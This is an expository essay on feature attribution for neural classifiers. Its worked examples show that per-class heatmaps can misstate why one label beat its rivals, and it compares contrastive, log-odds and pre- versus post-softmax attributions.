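# Do Per-Class Attributions Explain Why a Classifier Chose Its Winning Label?

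## Per-class attributions and the question they are asked to answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or short texts, into a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a network chose a particular label. Feature attribution is one of the most common ways to try to explain the choice. An attribution method takes a trained model and a single input and returns a signed number for each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column of a table. This number, called the feature's contribution, is meant to measure how much the feature raised or lowered the model's output. For images, the contributions usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

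A classifier outputs a score for each class, but an attribution method explains one number at a time. The usual practice is to explain only the winning class's score. People tend to read the resulting per-class attribution as the reason the model chose that label over the others. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the methods compute and on what someone who asks "why this label?" wants to know.

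### From input to label

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, write out the standard arrangement. An encoder, which can be as deep as one likes, turns the input $x$ into a vector $h$. A final linear layer holds one row of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the dot product of that row with $h$ is the class's logit:

$$f_c(x) = w_c \cdot h$$

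A logit is a raw score, with no fixed scale, and it can be negative. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The label is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability, because softmax keeps the order. Logits of 5, 4 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The class with the 5 is the winning class, the class with the 4 is the runner-up, and the score gap between them is 1. (Logits of 105, 104 and 101 would have given exactly the same probabilities.)

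*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) reports a bird classifier that mislabeled a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221, leaving 0.048 for all other species combined. Anyone trying to understand this mistake will want to know about those two classes in particular.

### Baselines, completeness and linearity

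A contribution is always measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or an input suited to the kind of data, such as a blurred copy of the image. Some methods average over a set of baselines.

Write $f$ for the score under explanation, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the contribution of feature $i$. An attribution has completeness if the contributions add up to the score minus its value at the baseline:

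$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

An attribution method is linear if the attribution of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions, so that $f = a f_1 + b f_2$ implies $\phi_i(f) = a\,\phi_i(f_1) + b\,\phi_i(f_2)$. Linearity will matter because the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of this kind.

Such axioms are useful because many different lists of contributions could fit the same prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown contributions as features and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many lists would fit. The axioms narrow the choice, but the result still depends on the baseline, as an example from Sarpong and Commey shows. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated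 Gradients (defined below) gives each feature a contribution of 1/2. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the features 0 and 1. Both lists add up to the right total, but the second gives the first feature nothing because that feature already has its final value at the baseline.

### What the methods compute

Eight methods recur in the research on this question. The formulas below follow Sarpong and Commey, and $f$ is the score of the chosen class.

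- The gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score moves when feature $i$ moves a little. It can sit near zero for a feature that matters a great deal, if the function happens to be flat around that input.
- Gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, multiplies that rate by the feature's own value, which amounts to a crude estimate of what the feature adds compared with a value of zero.
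- Integrated Gradients, $(x_i - x'_i)\,\bar{g}_i$, multiplies the change in the feature by $\bar{g}_i$, the average of the gradient for feature $i$ over every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice programs approximate that average with somewhere between 20 and 300 steps along the line.
- The Shapley value, $\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$, comes from the theory of cooperative games. Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present; the formula gives the average gain from adding feature $i$, over every order in which one could add the features. SHAP is the family of practical methods built on it. Exact computation takes $2^d$ evaluations, so beyond about 20 features programs generally have to approximate.
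- LIME switches random subsets of features off, records the score each time, and fits a simple model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the results, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Samples close to the original input weigh more in the fit, and the coefficients $\phi_i$ are the contributions.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and redistributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Under its basic rule a unit $i$ receives $\sum_j s_{ij} R_j$, where $R_j$ is the amount already assigned to unit $j$ of the next layer and $s_{ij}$ is the fraction of unit $j$'s total input that came from unit $i$. The total stays the same from layer to layer.
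- Grad-CAM, $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$, works on image networks. $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer (a coarse grid that records where in the image some pattern turned up), $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over the grid, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Programs then enlarge the coarse result to the size of the image.
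- Occlusion, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$, covers a patch $p$ of the input with a neutral value and measures how far the score drops.

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are both complete and linear, given a fixed baseline and, for Shapley values, a fixed rule for representing absent features. The plain gradient is linear but not complete. Sarpong and Commey say that gradient times input is complete only when the model is linear, which is a little too strict. Wang and Wang point out that in ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros, so it must be complete there too.

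The methods also differ in how they treat the sign of an attribution. The raw gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME, LRP under its basic rule and occlusion all return signed numbers, where a minus means that the feature lowered the score (or, for the raw gradient, that more of the feature would lower it). Two very common kinds of heatmap discard the sign. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map for images, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it, takes the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class looks as bright as one that counts strongly for it. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative regions. Wang and Wang omit the ReLU when they use Grad-CAM because they want to see the regions that support other classes.

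### Which output gets explained

By default, attribution methods explain the logit of a single class. Sarpong and Commey's survey, which appeared in July 2026, still defines the function being explained, for problems with many classes, as the pre-softmax score of one target class. The survey sorts the methods by five choices: how to represent an absent feature, which baseline to use, which path, which perturbations, and which rule for passing scores backwards. All five concern how to divide up a score that has already been chosen.

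Papers do not always distinguish a class's probability from its logit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, use one symbol in their notation table for the "probability or logits" of a class. Wang and Wang criticize this ambiguity. By their account, Integrated Gradients and most perturbation methods were designed to explain the probability, while most other methods that work backwards through the network explain the logit. But classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step, so attribution packages such as Captum and TorchRay often explain the logit even when the method was designed to explain the probability. The two explanations can differ considerably, because a class's logit depends on that class's row of weights and no other row, whereas its probability depends on every class's logit.

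### Three questions about one label

Someone who looks at a heatmap for the winning class might have any of these in mind:

- Why is this class's score high?
- Why did this class beat that one?
- What change to the input would alter the label?

Why a class scored high is a different question from why it beat a particular rival. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's widely cited survey of philosophy and psychology, contains a small table of arthropods that illustrates the difference. A fly has six legs, no stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and two wings. A bee differs from the fly only in having a stinger and four wings, and a beetle only in having two eyes. If a classifier follows this table and labels an image "fly", its score for "fly" is high because all five traits fit. But it chose "fly" over "bee" only because of the missing stinger and the number of wings, and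 "fly" over "beetle" only because of the number of eyes. The question about the score therefore has one answer, while the question about the choice has one for each rival class. The rival named in the question is called the foil, and an attribution of the difference between two scores, rather than of one score, is called a contrastive attribution.

In this example, explaining the difference between the classes also seems to answer the question about changes, since giving the fly two eyes would make it a beetle, but this is only because the table is simple. In the product model, if the score gap between two classes is $x_1 x_2 - 0.4$, the winner leads by 0.6 at the input $(1, 1)$, and each feature contributes 1/2 to the gap from a baseline of zeros. Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so the gap falls to −0.4 and the label flips, even though subtracting that feature's 1/2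 from 0.6 would leave the winner ahead by 0.1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat the search for small changes that affect the prediction as a separate branch of research, called counterfactual explanation. Miller similarly distinguishes between imagining a cause away and imagining a different outcome in place of the actual one, and the foil belongs to the second kind of "what if".

Wang and Wang made two Grad-CAM heatmaps for the albatross photograph, one for "northern fulmar" and one for "black-footed albatross", and both highlighted the bird. That is a sensible explanation of why each score was high, but it barely helps explain why the network mistook one seabird for the other.

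### Why P rather than Q?

The argument that "why this label?" is normally a question about why one label beat the others comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) sets out the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has far too many causes, so we have to select among them. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* argues that this selection often depends on an unspoken comparison. An Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains the same famine by the government's failure to stock food. They don't disagree, because the peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

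Lipton considers three accounts of contrastive explanation and first rejects the "exclusion" account, which he associates with Dennis Temple. On this account, one explains the event on its own and then adds that, since it happened, the alternative could not have. Someone who reads the winning class's heatmap as the reason for the label does the same, explaining why the fulmar score was high and adding that only one class can win. Lipton objects that the account yields the same explanation whatever the foil. If Johnson won a race at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who does badly in thin air, and yet fail to explain why he beat Williams, who is as much of a high-altitude specialist as Johnson. A per-class attribution has the same defect, if it is one, because the contributions to the fulmar score are the same whether the rival class is albatross or toaster.

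David Lewis had proposed a better test: an explanation should cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton found a flaw in this test using Lewis's own example. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have caused him to go to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of the event that has no counterpart for the alternative.

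Lipton acknowledges that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, and he leaves open what to say when several differences pull in opposite directions. Both problems are easier to handle for classifiers. Although the classifier did not choose the foil label, the network computed that label's logit from the same input and in the same pass as the winner's, so anyone can check whether a feature that raised the winner's score also raised the foil's. When many features have opposing effects, signed numbers are at least a candidate for tallying them.

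Lipton says that many why-questions are contrastive. Miller goes further, concluding from the psychological literature that people only ever ask for contrastive explanations, even when they leave the foil unsaid. He admits that this creates a problem for machines. In "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil could be leaving the door shut, opening the window instead, or letting Michael open the door, and each foil requires a different answer. Defaulting to "rather than not opening it" doesn't help because, as Lipton showed, answering that means listing all the causes. For a classifier, the runner-up is a reasonable default foil because it came closest to winning, although a user may well have had another class in mind.

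According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions are about a plain fact and have no hidden foil. People ask these out of curiosity about how the fact fits into the world, and the right answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. Contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected happens. Many questions about a classifier are plain ones, such as where in an image the evidence for "fulmar" lies, or whether the network has picked up on the bird or the rock behind it. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, began as a way to draw a coarse map of the regions that activate a given class, and a per-class attribution is suited to that task. Wang and Wang argue strongly for contrastive explanations, but they concede that explaining a single output is enough when the model predicts a quantity, or when it uses one number to choose between two classes, since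 that number already expresses the contrast.

The philosophy seems to establish what kind of explanation people usually want when a label surprises them, but not whether a given list of attributions provides it. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues take the contrastive side and limit their study to why a model chose one class over another. In a footnote, they set aside the question of why a class received its particular probability.

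### Faithful, plausible, reliable

The albatross heatmaps covered the bird, and a heatmap that covers the bird looks right. That is a poor reason to trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two virtues that researchers had often run together. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, from the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020)

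 defines plausibility more bluntly, as the power to convince people of the model's prediction whether or not the prediction is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

An explanation can easily convince people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, although the highlights carry no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because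 anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Wang and Wang similarly caution that the object in an image is not necessarily the correct thing to highlight, since the network may have relied on a person standing in the corner.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. Heatmaps in particular rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the product model above violates it.

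An attribution could be perfectly faithful to the winning logit, showing exactly how each feature moved it, and still mislead someone about why the classifier chose that label, because the same features may have moved the runner-up's logit just as far. A per-class attribution is reliable for explaining the choice of label to the extent that the signs and sizes of its contributions support correct conclusions about that choice. A feature with a positive contribution should have helped the winning class against the foil, and one with a negative contribution should have hurt it. A feature with a contribution twice as large as another's should have made about twice the difference to the gap between the two classes' scores.

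## The score gap and the winning class's contributions

This example uses a linear classifier with three features, three classes (A, B and C) and a baseline input of zeros. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's contribution to a class is the feature's value times the class's weight for it. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values and occlusion all give this number for a linear model with a zero baseline. For one input, the contributions are as follows.

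| | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (logit or gap) | 7 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.182 | 0.002 | | |

Class A wins and class B is the runner-up. The per-class attribution for A assigns five of A's seven points to feature 1, so a heatmap would show that feature as by far the main reason for the label. But feature 1 contributed more to B than to A, so it reduced A's lead by half a point. Feature 2 looks minor in A's attribution, but it added 2 points to A's lead, bringing it to 1.5.

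Setting the features to zero one at a time confirms this. Without feature 1 the logits are 2, 0 and 0, so A loses 5 points and still wins. Without feature 2 they are 6, 6.5 and 1, so A loses only 1 point but the label changes to B. Without feature 3 they are 6, 4.5 and 1, and the gap between A and B stays at 1.5. Features 2 and 3 contribute equally to A, but feature 2 decides the label, while feature 3 doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

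The per-class attribution therefore gets both the sign and the size wrong for the question "why A rather than B?". It does fairly well for "why A rather than C?", since feature 1 is the main reason A beat C. In a linear model, the error equals the feature's contribution to the foil's score, which is small for C and large for B. Runner-up classes often resemble the winner, so the error could well be large in practice, though an invented example can't show how common this is.

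### Subtracting one attribution from another

The last two columns of the table come from plain subtraction, and the same subtraction works for deep networks as long as the attribution method is linear. Putting weights of 1 and −1 into the definition of linearity gives

$$\phi_i(f_A - f_B) = \phi_i(f_A) - \phi_i(f_B).$$

This step doesn't require the network to be linear, but both attributions must use the same baseline and the same rule for absent features. For LIME, they must also use the same random samples and no separate feature-selection step. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) make a related observation about classifiers with a linear final layer. For several methods, including LRP, LIME, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the attribution of a class is a weighted sum of the attributions of the units feeding that layer.

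Completeness also carries over, but real networks don't generally score all classes equally on a blank image. If a network already scored A 1 point above B at the baseline, the features would account for only 0.5 points of a 1.5-point gap.

One can skip the subtraction and run the attribution method directly on the difference between the two classes' scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the margin between the logits of a target class and a foil, using concepts extracted automatically from a network's internal activations as features. Averaging the signed results over a set of inputs where the network confuses the two classes gives a profile of the boundary between them.

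The subtraction fails for Grad-CAM in its usual form because of the final ReLU. If the three features are three places in an image and the contributions in the table are the map's values before the ReLU, the finished maps are (5, 1, 1) for A and (5.5, 0, 1) for B. The correct difference is (−0.5, 2, 0). Subtracting the finished maps gives (−0.5, 1, 0), which loses the evidence against B. Running Grad-CAM on the gap gives (0, 2, 0), which loses the evidence against A.

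Absolute values cause the same trouble. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, had to remove such steps before extending Wang and Wang's contrasts to other methods. FullGrad, a gradient method that normally takes absolute values, produced maps that were negative everywhere once they removed that step, and the contrast became visible only after they rescaled the maps.

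### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more general case against reading one logit by itself. Take any function $g$ of the input and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x)$. The probabilities don't change:

$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = p_c$$

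Adding the same function $g$ to every logit changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_c$ to $\nabla f_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, one can give a chosen logit practically any gradient without changing any predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an individual logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own.

In the example, subtracting 6 from feature 1's contribution to every class changes the contributions to −1 for A, −0.5 for B and −5 for C, and the logits to 1, −0.5 and −5. If the feature's value is 1, this means lowering its weight by 6 in all three classes. A still has probability 0.816, and the new classifier gives the same probabilities as the original on every other input too. Yet feature 1, which was A's strongest supporting feature, now appears as evidence against A. Its contributions to A's gaps over B and C remain −0.5 and +4, and removing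 it still gives logits of 2, 0 and 0.

Several researchers have made the same point about particular methods. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that a unit with the same weight for every class has no effect on the softmax output, and proposes subtracting the average weight across classes from each class's weight. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that in class activation maps, adding a constant to one feature map's weight for every class brightens the heatmap wherever that feature map is active. Subtracting a large enough constant turns positive contributions negative, so bright regions vanish.

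Gairola and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They compare two final layers that sit on the same frozen network and give identical predictions for every input. For each, they draw LRP maps for the class "bighorn" on a grid of images from different classes. The bighorn's cell of the grid received 65.7% of the positive contributions with one final layer and 11.9% with the other.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a version for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map for a class adds up exactly to the class's logit. One can add an arbitrary map to every class's map, and the totals still produce the same probabilities. The pairwise differences between maps stay the same, and they are enough to recover the probability. Writing $G_s$ for A's gap over class $s$, which is the sum of the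 corresponding difference map,

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{s \neq A} e^{-G_s}}.$$

With the gaps of 1.5 and 6 from the example, this gives 0.816 again. The gaps leave out only the logits' common level, which doesn't affect the prediction.

Training doesn't leave the common level entirely arbitrary, which gives some force to the objection that a shifted copy is a different network from the trained one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the slope of the usual training loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These slopes sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent on the final layer leaves the sum of the classes' weight rows at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum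 towards zero.

So a per-class attribution in a network trained this way is less arbitrary than the shift argument alone suggests. But the starting weights and the penalty determine the shift, and neither has anything to do with why the network chose one class over another. Making the weight rows sum to zero also doesn't help with the question about B. In the example, subtracting a third of each feature's total from all three classes would do this, but feature 1's contribution to A would still be +1.17.

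### Why logit gradients still look meaningful

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is strange that heatmaps made from them so often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier's logits also define a model of what the inputs look like. Let

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, it follows that $\log p(x \mid c) = f_c(x) + \text{constant}$, and the gradient of the logit is the gradient of $\log p(x \mid c)$. It indicates how to alter an image so that it becomes a more typical member of class $c$, according to a density model that nobody set out to train.

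Adding $g$ to every logit changes this implicit density without changing the classifier's predictions, so accurate classification doesn't guarantee that the density resembles that of real images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that it does in ordinary networks, and that this is why the gradients look meaningful. They tested this in 2020 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that reached 78.01% accuracy. One training penalty, score matching, brought the implicit density closer to that of the data, and an opposite penalty moved it further away.

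To check that the penalties worked, Srinivas and Fleuret generated images by following each network's logit gradients from random starting points and asked a separately trained classifier to recognise them. It recognised 59.47% of the images from the ordinary network, 72.75% from the score-matched one and 16.40% from the one pushed away from the data. The quality of the gradient maps followed the same order. When they replaced the pixels that a map ranked least important, the score-matched network kept the largest share of its accuracy and the network pushed away from the data kept the smallest.

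A network that tolerates damage better would also do well on that test, so Srinivas and Fleuret ran a second one, using the maps from every network to pick out pixels that were unimportant to the same ordinary network. The score-matched network's gradients identified these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This result is odd if a gradient map describes how one particular classifier decides, but not if it mostly describes what images of a class look like. The experiments support the hypothesis, though they used small images, and score matching reduced accuracy by about six points. Srinivas and Fleuret also do not explain why ordinary training would align the implicit density with the data. They advise avoiding tools based on logit gradients or, failing that, using them only on networks trained with score matching or with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

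On this account, feature 1's +5 means that the feature makes the input look much more like a typical A, but it makes the input look even more like a typical B. If the classes are equally common, the score gap equals $\log \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)}$, so anything equally typical of both classes cancels out.

### Max, mean and weighted contrast

With more than two classes, someone has to decide which rivals to subtract. Wang and Wang compare three schemes, all of the form

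$$\phi_i^A - \sum_{s \neq A} \alpha_s\, \phi_i^s,$$

where $\phi_i^s$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to class $s$ and the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. Max contrast puts all the weight on the runner-up. Mean contrast gives each of the $n-1$ rivals a weight of $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of classes. Weighted contrast, their own proposal, applies softmax to the rivals' logits:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k \neq A} e^{f_k}}$$

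In the example B has a weight of 0.989 and C a weight of 0.011.

| | A's attribution | Max | Mean | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −0.45 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change the result of any of the three schemes, because the weights add up to 1 and the added amount cancels. Max contrast addresses why A won over B, while weighted contrast addresses roughly why A won over all the other classes, with each rival counted in proportion to its probability. The two give nearly the same result here because B holds almost all of the probability that A doesn't.

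Mean contrast gives every rival equal weight, however low its score. Feature 1 therefore comes out positive, because its +4 against C outweighs its −0.5 against B. In a classifier with hundreds of classes, the runner-up would barely affect the result. Wang and Wang found, and Eriksson and colleagues confirmed, that on bird photographs the mean contrast looks almost identical to the original map. Both groups attribute this to the division by the number of rivals. The argument about weight rows suggests another reason. If the contributions to all $n$ classes add up to zero, the rivals' contributions add up to minus A's, so the mean contrast is exactly $n/(n-1)$ times A's own attribution, or about 1.005 times with 200 bird species.

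Mean contrast can therefore remove the arbitrary shift without explaining much about the actual choice. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the DeepLIFT method, recommends subtracting the average contribution over all classes, and Setpal and Liu do the same when they merge their pairwise maps into one. Both versions equal the mean contrast multiplied by $(n-1)/n$.

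### From weighted contrast to probability

The weights in weighted contrast may look like one choice among many, but they follow from asking what moves the odds. The odds of A are $p_A/(1-p_A)$, the probability of A divided by the probability of everything else. The softmax denominators cancel, so

$$\log \frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} = f_A - \log \sum_{s \neq A} e^{f_s}.$$

Differentiating with respect to feature $i$ gives

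$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \log \frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} = \frac{\partial f_A}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq A} \frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k \neq A} e^{f_k}}\, \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_i},$$

and the fraction is $\alpha_s$. The weighted contrast of the logit gradients is therefore the gradient of the log-odds.

The gradient of the probability differs only by a common factor. Lerma and Lucas write out the chain rule through the softmax:

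$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x_i} = p_A \left[ (1 - p_A)\, \frac{\partial f_A}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq A} p_s\, \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

Since $p_s = (1 - p_A)\,\alpha_s$, taking $1 - p_A$ outside the brackets leaves $p_A(1-p_A)$ times the weighted contrast. In the example the factor is 0.15. It is the same for every feature, so the two gradients have the same signs and feature rankings, and their heatmaps are identical after rescaling. Wang and Wang therefore run the attribution method once on the probability instead of computing an attribution for each class and combining them. They show that this works for the gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM without its ReLU.

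They also include Integrated Gradients, reasoning that it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. The two are equal for the logits but not for the probability, because softmax breaks the scaling property that the equality depends on. The three-feature example is a network without biases, and Integrated Gradients on A's probability gives its features 0.054, 0.393 and 0.036. These add up to 0.483, the rise in probability from 1/3 at the baseline to 0.816 at the input. Feature 1's attribution is positive, although its weighted contrast is −0.45.

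The signs differ because the weights $\alpha_s$ change along the path. At the baseline, all three logits are zero, so B and C count equally and feature 1's weighted contrast equals its mean contrast, +1.75. As the input moves towards its actual value, B's logit rises above C's. The weighted contrast turns negative just before the halfway point and ends at −0.45. Integrated Gradients averages over the whole path, so it credits feature 1 with beating C, even though C is no longer a close competitor by the end. For the gap between A and B, the weights are fixed at 1 and −1, and Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 −0.5, as the other methods do.

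### When the foil isn't the only rival

Removing a feature with a negative weighted contrast can make the classifier less sure of A. Removing feature 1 entirely lowers A's probability from 0.816 to 0.787. B's probability also falls, from 0.182 to 0.107, but C's rises from 0.002 to 0.107 because feature 1 had been keeping it low.

The weighted contrast is a slope, and it is accurate for small changes. Cutting feature 1 by a tenth raises A's probability to 0.822. The probability keeps rising to a peak of 0.839, when a little under half of the feature is left, and then falls. When the feature is gone, B and C are tied, and the weights that produced −0.45 no longer apply.

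Max contrast compares A only with B here, and its score of −0.5 for feature 1 is correct because removing the feature increases A's lead over B by 0.5. But a user could still draw the wrong conclusion from that score. Suppose C's contributions were 1, 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 1, 0 and 0. C's logit would be 4, and B would still be the runner-up with 5.5. Removing feature 1 would then leave A with 2, B with 0 and C with 3, so A would lose the label to C even though the feature had reduced A's lead over B. Predicting how a large change will affect the label requires the winner's gap over every class that might overtake it, and even that is enough only if the contributions keep their values after the change, as they do in a linear model.

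### Classifiers with one score

None of this applies to a two-class classifier with a single output. It converts one score $y$, the log-odds of one class against the other, into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$. With two logits and a softmax, the same probability is $1/(1 + e^{-(f_A - f_B)})$, so $y$ corresponds to the gap $f_A - f_B$. Wang and Wang prove that training by gradient descent leads to equivalent models in the two cases, with $w_A - w_B$ corresponding to the single weight vector. Unlike a shift common to both logits, any shift in $y$ changes the probability.

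If A and B were the only classes in the example, a single-score classifier would have $y = 1.5$, with contributions of −0.5, 2 and 0. A per-class attribution for the two-logit version would give 5, 1 and 1. The two classifiers make the same prediction for every input, but their standard explanations give opposite signs for the first contribution, which is the largest in the two-logit version.

Using a separate sigmoid for each class also removes the freedom to shift every logit by the same amount. The loss used to train such classifiers penalizes raising all the logits together, because this increases the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes. Gairola and colleagues recommend training the final layer this way, and report that the resulting maps locate the right object more reliably. Oh and Noh keep the original softmax layer to choose the label, train a copy of it with sigmoids, and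 draw the heatmap from the copy. This fixes the sign of a contribution, but the heatmap then explains a layer that did not choose the label.

Even when the sigmoid layer chooses the label, each of its scores compares a class with its own absence. If the logits in the example belonged to sigmoids, A and B would both have probabilities above 0.99. Feature 1's +5 would be a good explanation of why the classifier predicts that an A is present, even though the feature added 0.5 more to B's logit than to A's.

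### Before or after the softmax

The relation between contrasts and probabilities helps with an older argument over whether to explain the score before or after the softmax. Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining the probability. They point out that if a feature moves every logit at the same rate $K$, the gradient of the probability is zero, as it should be, while the gradient of the logit is $K$, which can be large or small. Two such features could even swap ranks by logit gradient between training runs without changing the network's predictions.

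Lerma and Lucas also argue that, for a correctly classified input, the gradient of the winning class's probability alone determines the gradient of the loss, whereas with logits one needs the gradients for all the classes. They add that the standard loss applies a softmax internally before comparing the output with the right answer, even in software versions that accept logits. This is their answer to the possible objection that the logits are the network's real output and the probabilities a convenient way to display them.

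The main argument on the other side is saturation. When the predicted probability is close to 1, it can barely change, and its gradient is close to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates the problem with two inputs to a sigmoid. One input alone brings the output almost to 1 and gets a contribution of 0.5. When the other input also raises the output, each gets only 0.25, so an input that contributes more to the logit need not receive a higher score. The paper therefore explains the score before the final function. Lerma and Lucas also allow for saturation, and suggest using the logit for Grad-CAM and the probability for methods that average gradients along a path.

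Most of the disagreement comes from the factor $p_A(1-p_A)$, which shrinks every feature's gradient equally. At a probability of 0.9999, the factor is about 0.0001. Rescaling a heatmap of a single input removes this effect unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. The factor matters when comparing contributions across inputs, or when a method averages gradients over points where the factor differs. The gradient of the log-odds doesn't include this factor, so it has the advantage that Lerma and Lucas want from the probability without the saturation.

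Lerma and Lucas suggest a third option, the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is $1-p_A$ times the weighted contrast, so it still vanishes as the network becomes certain. The formula explains their results in an example on a standard image network. The maps for the probability and its logarithm were almost indistinguishable with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one point, but visibly different with RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients along a path.

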